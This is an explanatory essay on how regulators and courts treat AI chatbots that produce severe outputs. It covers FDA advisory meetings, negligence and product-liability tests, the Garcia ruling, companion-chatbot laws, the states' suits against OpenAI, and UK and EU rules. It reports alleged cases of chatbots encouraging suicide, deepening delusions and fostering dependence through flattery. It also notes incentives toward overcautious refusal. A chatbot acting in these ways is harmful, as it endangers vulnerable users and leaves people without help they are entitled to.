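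The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the case that committee members considered, in which an adult with major depression refuses to see a therapist but is willing to use a prescribed chatbot at home. Members thought such a device could give people earlier and wider access to therapy, but they worried that it might invent information or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

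The FDA then asked about versions that people could buy without a prescription, including one that would itself diagnose depression. Committee members considered all of these significantly riskier and wanted more evidence for them because users would have less supervision. They also wanted much stronger evidence before people under 22, a more vulnerable group, used even the prescribed version.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records no proposal for a maximum rate of severe outputs or missed crises. An FDA official recommended managing the risks under ISO 14971 and cited a missed crisis as an example of a hazard. Committee members wanted trials to report how often a device missed a safety event and to compare the device with a better control than a waiting list. Those trials would provide the data needed to set a limit.

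Speakers disagreed about whether regulators could evaluate a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called it nearly impossible, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted manufacturers to show before approval how a model's behaviour might drift. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, thought developers should test their models continually while the FDA audited the process. The agency already has a procedure for reviewing planned changes to an AI device in advance. This works when the developer knows what will change, but a new model may behave in ways nobody planned.

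Jacobson also warned against expecting perfection, and compared the devices to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers. A similar limit for a mental health chatbot could be that it misses no more crises than a trained clinician reading the same conversations. Researchers could test this standard, and it would avoid the need to choose a number in the abstract. But a fault in a popular model affects all its users, who far outnumber one clinician's patients. It is also unclear which human a general chatbot should be compared with, because many of its users would otherwise have talked to a friend or to nobody.

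In August 2026 the FDA followed the meeting with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on risk assessment, evidence before approval and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper poses 26 questions and is not even draft guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but wants it to exclude software that does not legally count as a medical device.

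These two factors could help the FDA decide how much evidence to demand from a manufacturer, since an unsupervised chatbot for suicidal patients would rate high on both. But neither measures frequency, so they could not show whether 1 missed crisis in 1,000 is acceptable. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have set a numerical limit on severe chatbot outputs.

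## What the law asks of deployers

Regulators have not set a numerical limit on harmful outputs, so courts decide after an injury whether a deployer was careful enough. American courts weigh the severity and likelihood of the harm against the burden of preventing it, but they do this case by case and almost never name an acceptable rate. Most newer statutes require specific precautions rather than setting a rate.

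### Negligence and the Hand formula

The best-known version of this weighing comes from United States v. Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. If the precaution prevents only some accidents, *P* should be the amount by which it reduces the probability.

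The illustrative service would need about 240 full-time reviewers to read every conversation its classifier flags. Suppose each costs $50,000 a year and the team would prevent half of the deaths from severe outputs. The burden is $12 million a year. Valuing a death at $14.2 million gives opposite answers for the two rates of severe outputs considered earlier:

| Severe outputs | Expected deaths per year | Yearly loss prevented | Negligent not to hire the reviewers? |
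|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations | 0.078 | $0.55 million | No |
| 1 in 286 crisis conversations | 2.7 | $19 million | Yes |

The table leaves out non-fatal injuries, which would raise the loss, and the privacy that users give up when strangers read their conversations, which would raise the burden.

A deployer that is careful on average can also be negligent towards a particular user. Suppose that after dozens of flags, the chance that one user's conversations will contribute to a death has risen to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $1,420, and a five-minute review costs about $2. This is why the 377 flagged messages matter so much to Adam Raine's family.

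Juries seldom multiply a harm's probability by its severity. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. In 1978 a California jury heard that Ford had put off cheap improvements to the Pinto's fuel system and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to $3.5 million. If a deployer writes down a severity weight, a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore read it to a jury. Avoiding measurement is not much safer, because negligence also covers risks that a company should have known about.

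### Tests for defective design

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the defendant was careless. Plaintiffs often claim negligence as well. Kristie Carrier's complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) brings both claims, each for ChatGPT's design and for a failure to warn.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), California's Supreme Court listed the main factors jurors can consider: how severe and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for consumers. Minor failures are relevant to the last factor, because a deployer could argue that a stricter classifier would have burdened millions of people with needless cautions.

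In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A deployer that has counted its false alarms and tested how stricter settings affect ordinary users is in a much better position to do this than one that only asserts that caution is annoying. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. The large gaps between models in simulated crisis conversations could help plaintiffs there, since a competitor's safer model suggests that a safer design was possible.

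Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use, regardless of how often it fails. Nobody expects a homework assistant to tell them to die, so an assistant that does this could fail the test even if it happens in only 1 in 100 million conversations. It is harder to say what an ordinary consumer expects from a fictional companion after ten months. California courts reserve the test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so it may not apply to chatbots, which a jury might need experts to understand. Florida's Supreme Court has been more receptive to the test and reaffirmed it in 2015.

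### Unusually fragile victims

Under the eggshell-skull rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full harm to a victim, even if a healthier person would have been hurt less. The rule could matter in a July 2026 suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves that OpenAI wronged him, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the same replies would have left most users unharmed. A court could still reduce the damages if his illness would have caused some of the harm anyway.

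The rule concerns the size of the injury and doesn't turn harmless conduct into a wrong. A chatbot's sensible answer to someone who has shown no sign of distress does not become negligent because the person was secretly in crisis. But OpenAI's own estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning makes it hard to call such users unforeseeable.

### Misuse, suicide and free speech

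According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on "misuse" and on limits to its liability. Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it, and a teenager ignoring the terms of use is easy to foresee. California juries can also divide the blame and reduce the damages to match. The misuse defence is stronger if the user had to work hard to get past the safeguards, so deployers have a good reason to make them difficult to bypass. A contractual limit on liability is weak against children, who can usually cancel their contracts.

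A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The oldest defence is that suicide is a deliberate act, so an earlier wrong is not the legal cause of the death. Courts make exceptions if the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does, or if the wrong produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to professional help. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those pastors. The families would answer that they are suing over a product that encouraged suicide, which the pastors did not do.

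If courts accept that distinction, they will treat encouragement more harshly than a missed sign of crisis or a refusal to talk. American law rarely punishes a failure to rescue, so a deployer worried only about lawsuits might prefer a chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as anyone mentions death. Some of the people it turned away would come to harm, but their families would find it much harder to sue.

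OpenAI makes a related argument in response to a woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised the First Amendment, but the widow of a man killed in the attack told the court that free speech protections cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

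For decades, courts have relied on the First Amendment to reject suits that blame a death on a song, film or game. The main dispute in the case over Sewell Setzer's death was whether the First Amendment also covers a chatbot's replies.

### The Garcia ruling

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only one of Megan Garcia's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and let the rest proceed. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

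| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived | The app can count as a product as far as its design is concerned |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law on sexual conduct towards minors | Survived | Neither side argued the point in enough detail |
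| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The company took Sewell's subscription fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and was not directed at his mother |

The wrongful death claim also survived. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it supplied part of the underlying technology and knew about the dangers.

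Conway considered the app's design separately from its characters' speech when deciding whether it was a product. Garcia could use product liability law to sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She could not use it to sue over what the characters said about suicide, because ideas and expressions are not products. But Conway added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That makes the distinction hard to apply, because a lawyer could describe almost any bad reply, even "Please die," as the result of a missing safeguard such as a filter.

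The decision on negligence weakens the suicide defence, at least in Florida. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for treating its control over the app as equivalent to custody. Conway still found that the defendants owed a duty, because they had exposed the public to a foreseeable danger and could reduce it.

On free speech, Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot) are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a person who writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular view is making an expressive choice, but that someone who relies on an AI model to identify hateful content may not be.

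The free-speech group FIRE objects in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train and tune a model. This is plausible for a way of talking that a company deliberately gave its chatbot, but much less so for a message nobody intended, like Gemini's. The argument is also risky for defendants, because a company that insists it chose how its chatbot talks is easier to hold responsible for that choice.

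Conway said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) records that she refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges do not have to follow it. Until an appeal court rules, Garcia gives deployers a reason to document their safeguards, because the surviving product claims concern what the company built or left out. A low rate of severe outputs would not rebut those claims.

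Later decisions have settled little. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but only because related state cases would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

### Reporting hazardous products

American product safety law comes closer than the courts to combining severity with frequency. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it has information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission considers the pattern of the defect, how many defective products are in use, how severe and likely the injury is, and who is exposed, including children. Under its rules, even one defective product can create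 a substantial hazard if the possible injury is serious.

Manufacturers must also report if three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in settlements or wins for the plaintiffs within a set two-year period. Character.AI's settlements with families in four states would probably have met that threshold if the rule covered its app.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's duty to report hazards probably doesn't cover a chatbot on its own, because the Commission regulates physical articles such as toys and heaters. It would cover a talking doll with a chatbot inside. A similar duty for chatbots would require deployers to assess early warning signs instead of waiting for a proven rate of harm. Deployers would then have a reason to investigate the first few severe outputs quickly, but also a reason not to look for them, unless the law also penalized failing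 to look.

### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. An operator may not offer one without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish that protocol. The protocol must include referring suicidal users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

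Compliance with SB 243 depends on an operator's precautions, so a severe output despite a sound protocol is not necessarily a violation. An operator with no protocol breaks the law even if its chatbot never harms anybody. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The count alone can't show whether a high number reflects many people in crisis or many false alarms. Since missing a referral is riskier for the company than adding one, the law encourages needless referrals.

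New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. They also limit techniques that keep minors talking, which addresses the long conversations in the lawsuits more directly than a referral rule does. *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that a bill proposed by Canada's government would require chatbot makers to provide crisis intervention and would fine those that don't.

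What the law requires of deployers depends heavily on which products it covers. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted from state laws. Exempting general assistants would be hard to justify on safety grounds, since Raine and Carrier both used ChatGPT. It would also reward companies for relabelling a companion as an assistant.

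### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection laws. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They object even to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. They also describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

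The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and on 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide policies. No chatbot can have a failure rate of zero, but this doesn't answer the main charge, because a company can lawfully sell an imperfect product if it is honest about the imperfections. A better argument for OpenAI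 would be that its safety claims were accurate and that it had evidence for them when it made them.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the new version is safer. If it is, a court would have less reason to order further safeguards but could still penalize OpenAI for earlier statements.

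These suits are about whether the company's claims were true, and single outputs and rates matter only as evidence of that. The size of a penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each one, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. For the illustrative service, the maximum would be $780,000 a year if each severe output were a violation, but $100 billion if showing a false claim to each of its 10 million users counted as a separate violation. No court would impose the second figure, but the threat of large penalties gives deployers a strong reason to check their safety claims before publishing them. It could also lead them to publish less, which would make severe outputs harder for outsiders to count.

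### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess their risk of carrying each kind of illegal content, including encouragement of suicide. Under guidance from the regulator, Ofcom, they rate each risk as negligible, low, medium or high, based on how likely the content is and how much harm it could do. This is a risk matrix with legal force, but unlike the EU's Safety Gate grid, it sets no numerical probability of injury for each level. Services with higher ratings have to take more precautions. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The possibility of a fine gives a deployer a reason to assess its risks carefully and record the assessment, but the extra precautions create some temptation to rate those risks as low.

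The Act mainly covers search engines and content that users share, so a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even then, a stray message like Gemini's, which told a student to die, might not count as illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime only if somebody intends it. For automated content, the intentions that matter under the Act are those of whoever controls the program, and Google plainly did not want its chatbot to send that message.

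Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The ban covers children and people with lasting mental illness, but someone in a brief suicidal crisis may not fit any of the three categories, even though they may be in the most danger.

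The ban applies to how a system affects vulnerable people, so a low rate of harmful replies across all users is no defence. Months of flattery that kept a deluded user talking might prove exploitation, though a single bad reply seldom would. So deployers have a reason to run separate tests of long conversations with vulnerable users.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological injury as well as death and physical harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

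The Directive also makes some defects easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. Replying "Please die" to a homework question is a very obvious malfunction, so one such output could be enough, however rare it was. A user who was only frightened for a day, with no recognised injury, would have no claim. Warm replies that gradually make a suicide plan sound reasonable are much less obviously a malfunction. For these, a court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

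If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective, so deployers have a reason to keep good records of their tests and safeguards. They also remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep a product safe. A deployer that learns of a severe output after release therefore can't rely on how safe the chatbot seemed at launch.
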